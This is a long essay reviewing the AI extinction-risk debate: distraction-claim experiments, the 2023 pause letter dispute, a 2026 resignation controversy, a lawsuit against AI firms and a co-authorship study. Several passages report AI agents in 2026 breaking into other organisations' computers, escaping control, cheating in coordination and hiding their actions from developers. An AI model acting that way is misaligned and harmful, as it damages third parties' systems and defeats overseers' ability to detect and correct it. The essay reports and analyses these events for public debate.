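The defenders' failed predictions go back further. Good thought in 1965 that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge said in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single project could suddenly leap far ahead of the rest of the world. Instead, large companies ran an expensive race, usually only months apart. DeepMind's steady index also fits poorly with the expectation that progress would take off once AI wrote the code.

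The misbehaviour has been different from the scenarios too. In the *AI 2027* ending that Pinker attacked, researchers find evidence that one model is misaligned, but the company carries on, and the model's successor seems well behaved until nobody can stop it. The agents of 2026 hid much less and left tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing. That is encouraging, although people know only about the agents they caught. Cotra fears that later agents will hide their actions better. She may well be right, but then a record with no incidents would look the same whether developers had solved the problem or stopped detecting it.

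Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review the same year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* and count the hacking ability, the breakouts and the coordinated cheating as steps towards the disaster their book describes. All three are real, and they are evidence against the view that AI would stay obedient by default. But the book's central claim is about machines much more capable than people, and no evidence from 2026 comes from such a machine.

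A fairer test of the intelligence explosion, using DeepMind's figures, would be whether progress accelerates as the share of code changes that need a person falls from 88 percent to almost nothing. No acceleration would be strong evidence against Good's idea, while progress that sped up sharply would count heavily against the critics.

There is no such test for predictions of extinction. The events of 2026, including the proofs, the break-ins and the arguments about what to call them, could easily have been the same whether developers eventually learn to control superintelligence or fail.

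## Surveys and experiments on whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics claim that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from the harms AI already causes. Researchers can test this claim with surveys and records, whereas nobody can test in advance whether AI will kill everyone. So far, researchers have mostly tested the least important part of the distraction claim.

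Before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) worried that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues.

### What the claim says

People who complain about distraction may mean any of these:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms, such as biased software and job losses.
- Journalists and legislators spend less time on present harms.
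- Donors and researchers put money and careers into preventing extinction that would otherwise have gone to present harms.

All of these claims compare the world with one that has less talk of extinction. So a defender can't answer them just by showing that interest in present harms has grown, because it might have grown faster with less of that talk.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.) In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. A further premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

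Whether each of the four effects is happening and whether talk of extinction causes it are separate empirical questions. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. The further premise is also mostly empirical, because it depends on whether the total amount of attention and money is fixed, so that any given to extinction risk must be taken from other problems.

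Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they admit some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to prevent extinction.

Their own evidence is rather weak. They point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks that OpenAI had opposed. But those outcomes don't show how much attention each issue took up, and legislators spent months on SB 1047 before it was vetoed.

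None of the four effects concerns what ordinary people worry about, which is the version that researchers have tested best.

### Headlines about catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

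In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups while the subject varied.

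Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
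|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
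| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *P* value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a value below 0.05 significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many would produce three or four significant results by chance alone, so they adjusted the *P* values upwards.

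The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't consistently make people take present harms less seriously, and in the first experiment they made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing those harms. Participants in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

The −0.42 does fit the distraction claim, though, and it only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found a small rise instead. Its unadjusted *P* value implies a rough 95 percent range from −0.2 to +0.4, which includes a slight fall but not one of 0.42. A simple average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could well be chance.

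The article's title is slightly stronger than its data justify. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that talking about long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to the problems AI causes now.

The ratings are also crude. Participants gave existential risks about the same potential impact as present harms and benefits, which, taken literally, would make the end of humanity about as significant as biased software. Perhaps they didn't take the question literally, or perhaps the scale's maximum was too low to show the difference.

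Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, while anyone who followed the news in 2023 had months of extinction talk. The experiments also measured only what people said and didn't test what they did later. Hoes and Gilardi's full list of 19 outcomes included signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

A bigger problem is that the survey questions may undo the distraction by reminding people of the harm. People who are distracted from biased software may still call it serious when a survey brings it up. It would be more revealing to ask them what worries them about AI and see whether they mention bias.

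The choice of control group also makes the experiment less likely to detect distraction. The control group read nothing, so the experiment measures the effect of adding news about extinction. In a real newspaper, that story would replace another, perhaps one about a faulty benefits system.

### A talk at Harvard and a test of slogans

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who put counterarguments to him, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies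 carried on largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but attendees chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. People who knew a little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

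People who choose to attend a talk with that title aren't typical. Even before Soares spoke, their median answer was 50 percent, while AI researchers had given 5 percent on a similar question in 2023. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who was one of the two people running the survey.

Kestin and Soares didn't ask about AI's present harms, so their survey can't show whether concern about those harms fell. Before the event, 93 percent agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 96 percent agreed afterward.

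*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that short messages about extinction are a poor way to rouse the public. The researchers, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants saw four messages at a time, fifteen times over, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs came top, those about children also scored well, and those about existential risk came last.

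Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit that they haven't tested these explanations on AI. Their method also measures only the relative strength of each message, so a theme can come last and still persuade some people. In polls, about 60 percent of the public say they are concerned about losing control of AI, though they don't seem to do much about it.

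If talk of extinction holds people's attention this poorly, it probably isn't crowding out their worries about work. Trippenbach and colleagues take the extinction risk seriously, but they want campaigners to talk about jobs and children. They hope governments will respond with safety tests, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe.

They also note that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public doesn't care much about. Talk of extinction could therefore dominate a summit even if most voters aren't interested in it.

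### Summits, laws and search data

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, think talk of extinction has distracted from present harms. They reviewed 167 papers on the risks and harms of large AI models and sorted these into 14 categories, covering harms to individuals, society and the natural world. The papers deal with problems such as discrimination, loss of privacy, mistreatment of workers and the consumption of natural resources. The team argues that Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process gave priority to speculative catastrophes instead, and calls this difference between the research and the policy discussions a "visibility gap".

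Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed the research carefully but didn't do the same for the summits' agendas, speeches or agreements, so they didn't measure the gap between the research and the summits.

Grunewald, whose 2023 review of the evidence Swoboda and colleagues rely on, found that three of the British summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle problems like bias. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side, accepted the summit as some evidence of distraction, but thought it natural for an international meeting to discuss global dangers.

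The rest of the review's evidence suggests that extinction talk did not distract from present harms. In October 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.) Well-known AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster while extinction was in the headlines than they had before. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a larger grant in August 2023 than in 2021.

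Grunewald also used Google search data to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations. Interest rose for two of them, Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League. It fell for copyright and, by a tiny amount, for "AI ethics". For the other ten, Grunewald couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Grunewald assumed that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, but says this isn't true. For example, a scandal at an AI company could increase both.

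The review is also three years old and covers only the first months after the alarm, when most legislators and foundations had barely had time to change their plans. It is good evidence that interest in present harms did not collapse immediately, but there was little reason to expect that it would.

Even if the visibility gap is real, talk of extinction may not have caused it. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues themselves attribute it to "power dynamics, private interests, and geopolitical priorities". A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country has reasons to ignore what they pay their data labellers, whether or not anyone talks about extinction.

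Attention to some present harms can also distract from others. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI companies and technical researchers have neglected addiction and the loss of skills while concentrating on hate speech, harmful content, malicious uses and misinformation. Critics want people to discuss most of those last four topics instead of extinction.

Grunewald came to think the argument about distraction was itself a distraction. Whether people resent legislators spending time on extinction risk depends on whether they consider the risk negligible or put it at, say, 10 percent, so they might do better to argue about the size of the risk. That is sensible advice, but legislators have limited time and still have to decide which issues to leave out.

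### What would settle it

Reading about extinction probably doesn't make people worry less about present harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people still rated present harms as serious after reading about extinction, though the results don't rule out a small effect or one that takes months to build up. An inexpensive improvement would be to send participants real articles for several weeks, replace some articles on present harms with articles on extinction, and then ask open-ended questions.

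Whether extinction talk distracts journalists and legislators from present harms is unsettled, as Freire and colleagues also conclude. The British summit fits the claim but Biden's order doesn't, and neither shows what governments would have done without such talk.

A study of the news could compare extinction warnings that come out on quiet days and get heavy coverage with those that come out during an election or a war and get little. Economists have studied disaster relief in this way, because a disaster that coincides with the Olympics gets less coverage. If the distraction claim is right, stories about AI's present harms should become rarer in the weeks after a heavily covered warning than in the weeks after one that got little coverage. Researchers would also have to count stories on other subjects, such as sport, in case extinction coverage displaces those instead.

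Methods for this counting already exist. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorts news coverage by type of harm, with existential threats as one category. *Regulating AI* (2026) similarly sorts the risks in reports by US state committees on AI, and compares how often the committees and researchers mention each one. That comparison would supply the data missing from one side of the visibility gap.

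Researchers could test whether extinction talk distracts legislators by offering briefings to several hundred state legislators and randomly assigning them to hear about either extinction or an unrelated subject, such as broadband. Over the next year, they would count each legislator's bills and questions on bias, surveillance and work. If those who heard about extinction produced fewer than the others, that would be much better evidence of distraction than critics have now. If they produced more, that would suggest that one worry about AI leads to another.

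Nobody has properly tested the claim that extinction talk draws money and talent away from work on present harms. The grants Grunewald cites show that AI ethics organisations could still raise money in 2023, but not whether they would have raised more if they hadn't had to compete with work on extinction. To find out, researchers could compare foundations that started funding work on extinction with similar ones that didn't, and see how each group's support for AI ethics changed.

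The best way to test whether AI safety draws talent away from AI ethics may be to compare people who narrowly won a place in an AI safety fellowship with people who narrowly missed one. These fellowships turn away many applicants, and the two groups are probably much alike. Researchers could follow both for five years. If many of the rejected applicants and few of the successful ones end up working on bias or surveillance, the fellowships are taking people from AI ethics, but not if the rejected applicants mostly join software companies.

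## The public disputes of 2023 and 2026

People argue about AI in public without waiting for randomised trials. In both March 2023 and September 2026, someone issued a frightening warning, reporters repeated it, and critics had a few days to answer.

### Two letters and a sentence

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprinted the terms. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute also wanted new regulators,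 watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for the harm AI causes.

It took one of its arguments from OpenAI, which had recently written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects should agree to limit how fast they add computing power. The institute replied: "We agree. That point is now." It also reminded readers that society has paused dangerous technologies before. (A footnote gave human cloning and, oddly, eugenics as examples.)

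The research the institute cited included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. They compared a language model to a parrot that strings words together by probability without knowing what they mean. They warned about the models' energy use, the prejudice in their training text, and people's readiness to see a mind behind fluent prose. They had not warned about machines too clever to control, and they disliked seeing their paper cited alongside such warnings.

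On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and come from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They also made the charge of determinism, arguing that the race to build larger models is a set of decisions companies make for profit, not a "preordained path".

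They had a point about the letter's wording, since the institute wrote about the disruption that AI "will cause", but the institute, like Yudkowsky, was asking developers to stop.

Mitchell raised a more practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". No agreed scale of power existed, so a lab could have kept training and claimed to be under the limit. The problem was partly fixable. Seven months later, President Biden's executive order required reports on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a crude measure of power that an inspector can still count.

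Despite their annoyance, Gebru and colleagues agreed with several of the institute's recommendations. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them endorsing watermarks and other ways to trace synthetic media, which they said they had themselves proposed in 2021. They complained that hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds" had overshadowed the sensible recommendations.

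In May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all signed it. None of them had signed the March letter. A six-month pause would have cost their companies a great deal, while the May statement committed them to nothing. This fits the theory that companies express general alarm but resist specific measures. The theory doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, who had just quit his job at Google, also signed only the May statement.

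| | Pause letter (March) | "Stochastic Parrots" authors (March) | Extinction statement (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Labs racing to build systems that nobody can control | Companies and people who deploy automated systems | AI, with no further explanation |
| Halt to the largest training runs | At least six months | Not requested | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks | Watermarks | Not mentioned |
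| Developers' responsibility | Liability for harm | Accountability for what their systems produce | Not mentioned |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent audits | Disclosure of training data and model design | Not mentioned |
| Workers | Help in coping with disruption | An end to exploitative practices | Not mentioned |

The two March documents differed on where the danger comes from, but most of their demands could have gone into the same bill. The difference affected only one major demand, the halt.

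### Coxon's thread

The alarm of 2026 began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and estimated the risk at more than 10 percent.

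Ball, a science writer, reports that Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight* the next evening, and that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Futrelle writes that by the weekend, one researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind had announced that they were leaving to join METR, with warnings much like Coxon's, and that new demands for regulation had come from Washington.

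Much of the commentary conflated Coxon's claim with Hubinger's. Coxon reported that the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of this decade, but gave no probability. Hubinger gave his own probability, for a period that runs to 2036. Spread evenly over the ten years, that risk would be about 1 percent a year.

Ball wonders why Coxon made such an impression when Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had been saying similar things for years. He suggests that the thread was a final straw for people already uneasy about AI. Futrelle more specifically points to the AI agents that had spent the summer breaking into other organisations' computers. He compares the reports to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one assumes there are more. In 2023 readers had no such reports and could rely only on what experts said.

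### What the critics said

Gebru replied on 11 September in the *WIRED* interview where she compared AI systems to a collapsed bridge. The headline quoted her saying all the talk of doom is "meant to distract us".

On 1 October she told Democracy Now! that claims of existential risk are overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". AI executives had just signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump, who, as Goodman recounts, called them "the most brilliant people in the world". Given his praise and the fact that nobody can enforce the standards, it is reasonable to suspect that the companies have captured their regulator. But capture would not show whether the danger is overblown, since tobacco companies influenced governments for decades while their product killed people.

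Bender was more concerned with the reporters. Ball quotes her lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", by which she meant that reporters treat industry insiders as the authorities on the industry. One example came on 23 September, when industry leaders, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI.

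Ball agrees that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best, and hardly asked where their claims came from. He had already gone further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), published in the magazine The New World, where he argues that working in the industry makes people *less* reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

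Bender and Ball are right that building a neural network doesn't qualify anyone to forecast the fate of civilisation. But Coxon was mostly testifying about his colleagues, and a former colleague is a decent witness to what people say at work. His testimony about Anthropic may be weaker evidence than the headlines implied, since Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, relays a report that Coxon had been there for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Ball's stronger claim requires comparing insiders' forecasts with outsiders', which he doesn't do. Both groups have made plenty of bad predictions, and some outsiders were wrongly certain about what language models would never do.

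His essay for Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is also unusual in making all three standard charges in one paragraph. He writes that the industry has exploited a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines (the charge of myth), cultivated an image of "super-smart men" whose inventions no one else can understand (close to the charge of magic), and presented technical progress as practically a law of nature (the charge of determinism). Once all this is in place, he says, "the narrative capture is complete".

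This is a good account of why a television presenter might have nothing to say except "wow". Ball then claims that the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities, but this concedes too much. A minister deciding whether a company may release its next model needs some idea of how likely the model is to do harm, and studying the framing won't provide that.

Other critics said similar things within days. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that accepting a choice between apocalypse and redemption means ignoring data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, thought apocalyptic ideas sustain a cycle of hype and the industry's demand for capital. In November, Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI*, introduced another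 interview with Gebru by asking whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applied the label "criti-hype" to Coxon and Hubinger and blamed journalists for repeating round numbers without asking for evidence. The complaint about journalists is fair, but Jones also writes that there is no evidence at all of AI improving itself. That is too strong, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, though people still direct the work.

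*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) responded to the panic with a reading list. It quotes Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which describes "Doomers" and "Boosters" as two sides of one coin. According to the book, both believe that AI's development is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will be beneficial in the end "if we play our cards right". That description fits Amodei quite well, but it doesn't fit somebody who resigns and accuses two companies of gambling with everyone's lives, and it fits Yudkowsky even less.

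*The AI Con* also calls the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent. The book came out in 2025, before the summer of break-ins, so repeating that claim afterward required further support. Bender and Hanna could argue that the break-ins were ordinary negligence by OpenAI, and one of the articles on their list does dispute that any model "escaped containment".

### The replies

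Futrelle's article, aimed at "AI risk deniers", appeared in The Nation, a left-wing American magazine whose readers might be expected to side with Gebru. The advice in its subheading is to be afraid and regulate aggressively, and his reasons have little to do with trusting Coxon.

The order of events supports his argument. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. It confirmed that they had attacked RubyGems, an important store of software code, after outside researchers discovered the attack, and it insisted that the agents' actions there were "benign". Companies that want to advertise a frighteningly powerful product don't usually wait for a reporter to reveal what it did and then play it down. Tenbarge's description of apocalyptic warnings as a tried and true way to build hype "based on literally nothing" may fit some interviews with executives,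 but it can't explain admissions like these.

The break-ins are evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, but they are much weaker evidence for Hubinger's 10 percent. Futrelle sometimes writes as though fear of the break-ins should settle whether that figure is right.

The journalist Kelsey Piper replied differently, remarking that the list of "real" problems had changed. The critics' articles largely support this. In 2023 the critics wrote mainly about biased software, underpaid data workers and synthetic media. In 2026 Lennard named data centres and weapons, while Tenbarge listed pollution, disinformation and apps that make fake nude pictures of real people.

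Piper's remark is awkward for anyone who claims to know which problems are real and which are speculative, because some of today's real problems were speculative a few years ago. But it doesn't refute them, because the uses of AI have changed and an honest list of its harms should change too. Some harms on the list are also older than they look. "Stochastic Parrots" discussed the environmental impact of language models in 2021.

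Alex Turner's case counts against the idea that people must choose between worrying about extinction and worrying about present dangers. He left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, one of the present dangers that critics say extinction talk obscures, and he still ranks extinction higher. His fear of extinction didn't stop him from noticing a present danger or giving up a job over it, though one man's case can't show what that fear does to most people's priorities.

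Pinker, who belongs to neither camp, took another position in November. He distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and supports only the former.

### What changed in three years

In 2026 the critics repeated most of their case from 2023. They again said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, exaggerates what AI can do and benefits the people who build it. Gebru and Bender, the best-known critics in 2023, held the same positions in 2026. Whether this was consistency or stubbornness depends on how much the summer's evidence should have changed their minds.

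The argument that the warnings themselves harm people by frightening them was new in 2026, or at least much more prominent. Tenbarge writes that the warnings terrorise the public, and that she got many messages from anxious people after she reposted a sceptical thread. Bender and colleagues say that friends, neighbours and relatives were asking them for reassurance. In 2023 they had addressed regulators and fellow professionals, and now they were also trying to reassure frightened readers. Needless fear is a real harm, but whether this fear is needless is the question in dispute, and critics who set out to calm people have a reason to answer it too quickly.

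Few people changed sides in public, but Joshua Gans did after reading the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Some politicians had also changed sides, and Bender and colleagues complain about "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" (after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Bernie Sanders) and about policymakers "who should know better".

Musk's conduct changed more than his opinions. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute that wrote it. That July he launched his own AI company. By November 2026 SpaceX, which he runs, was a defendant in a lawsuit brought by people who wanted it to stop.

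### A lawsuit built from the companies' own warnings

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's (2026) Associated Press report, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A six-month pause had seemed extreme in 2023, and Swenson gives no end date for the halt the nonprofits requested.

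The best known of the four is Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns on issues such as drug prices, privacy and corporate money in politics. The others are Heat Initiative, which works on children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI; and Irreplaceable Education Fund, whose name is on the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

The plaintiffs begin with the summer's hacking and then quote the companies' leaders at length. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime people would create some great companies. Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Musk talked of "summoning the demon". The plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," whereas most critics quote such remarks to mock them.

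The quotations vary a lot in value. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and it sounds like a joke. Amodei's 25 percent covers any future that goes very badly, including ones in which humanity survives, so it isn't an estimate of extinction. More interestingly, Anthropic told investors, in documents filed that same week for its sale of shares to the public, that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry may be able to cover. Companies can get into serious trouble for misleading investors, so this warning differs from a remark an executive makes on a podcast to seem important. But lawyers fill such documents with every risk they can imagine, because investors can't easily sue over a danger they were told about.

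The suit also creates a problem for the theory that warnings are advertising, because opponents can cite the warnings in court as a reason to shut the company down. If executives now stop talking about extinction, critics may conclude that the warnings were always for show, but lawyers would advise silence even if the warnings were sincere.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

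- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that all this amounts to a public nuisance, the kind of claim people bring against a polluting factory.

The case is much of what the critics asked for. Gebru wants companies to be liable under existing laws, and the plaintiffs are relying on an existing law against unfair business practices. They also make the charge of determinism, complaining in a sentence Swenson quotes that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable". That complaint resembles those of O'Sullivan and AI Now Institute, but the plaintiffs add "much less ones that could kill us all". Like Borretti, they think AGI is dangerous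 but not inevitable.

Public Citizen took this position while remaining critical of the industry. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. In response, Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accused the companies of fighting safeguards while calling for public money. A person can think the companies are hypocrites and still believe their warning, and the hypocrisy is arguably worse if the warning is true.

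The two camps can share some demands. A consumer group and a children's charity have joined a case about loss of control, and they seek the same remedy as people who fear extinction. But none of the five practices concerns bias, surveillance or working conditions, and neither DAIR nor AI Now Institute is among the plaintiffs. So far this looks more like consumer advocates adopting the safety community's worries than the two agendas merging. In 2023 the camps' demands overlapped on modest measures such as watermarks, while the plaintiffs now seek the drastic measure that Gebru and colleagues did not request.

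The plaintiffs' account supports the distraction claim in one respect. They say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from advanced AI. If that is true, worry about frontier models may have taken resources from campaigns about present harms. But the plaintiffs had a legal reason to say so. A private plaintiff under this California law must have lost money or property, and in 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet that test by diverting staff time to fight an unlawful practice.

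The companies' lawyers could build a decent defence from the September critics' arguments. If people who build AI have no special ability to predict catastrophe, as Ball maintains, then the chief executives' predictions are poor evidence that one is coming.

By 13 November no defendant had filed a response, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling. Bot Mutiny also mentions a September motion in which Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. It mentions a separate lawsuit too, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow down.

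### Who gets heard

The disputes of 2023 and 2026 show that critics and safety advocates can want the same laws while insulting each other's reasons, and that a consumer group can come to take the risk of extinction seriously. They don't show how common either of these is.

Signatures aren't much help for judging opinion. The pause letter had more than 2,000 within days and eventually over 30,000, but nobody knows how many people read it and declined to sign. The Future of Life Institute says in its *FAQs about FLI's open letter* (2023) that not all the signatories fully agreed with the letter, and that someone had maliciously added false names before it was ready. The newspaper columns of September 2026 are an even worse sample, because editors, mostly in Britain, Ireland and the United States, commissioned them from people with strong opinions and a few days to write.

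Both episodes are also documented because they were disputes. They were bound to make the field look divided, since a researcher who studies both biased software and runaway agents has little reason to publish an open letter about doing both.

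## Measuring the gap between AI safety and AI ethics research

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. Co-authorship shows who works with whom, even among researchers who never sign an open letter.

The researchers started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking") or 102 ethics keywords (such as "predictive policing"). On 225 hand-labelled papers, the lists caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were high, at 41 and 56 percent respectively. So the researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 matching papers and discard any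 that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

Roytburg and Miller sorted these papers by the keywords they matched. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, one that matched only ethics keywords counted as ethics, and the other 609 were mixed. They classed authors the same way, by combining the scores of each author's papers. After they dropped everyone with a single paper, 4,564 people remained, of whom 27 percent were safety authors, 22 percent ethics authors and 51 percent mixed.

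More than half of the regular authors had used both vocabularies, which complicates the paper's account of a schism between AI safety and AI ethics research.

### What 83 percent means

Roytburg and Miller's main result is about *homophily*, the tendency to work with people like oneself. They measure it as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same group.

Suppose three safety researchers have all written papers with one another, which makes three links. Three ethics researchers have done the same, and one of them has also written a paper with one of the safety researchers. Six of the seven links are within a group, so homophily, the share of links within a group, is 86 percent. Now add two researchers who work on both subjects, each of whom has written with two people from each group. That adds eight links, and homophily now depends on how we classify these two researchers.

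| Treatment of the two mixed researchers | Links within a group | All links | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| Class one as safety and one as ethics | 10 | 15 | 67% |
| Treat them as a third group | 6 | 15 | 40% |

The collaborations are the same in the last two rows, and only the labels differ.

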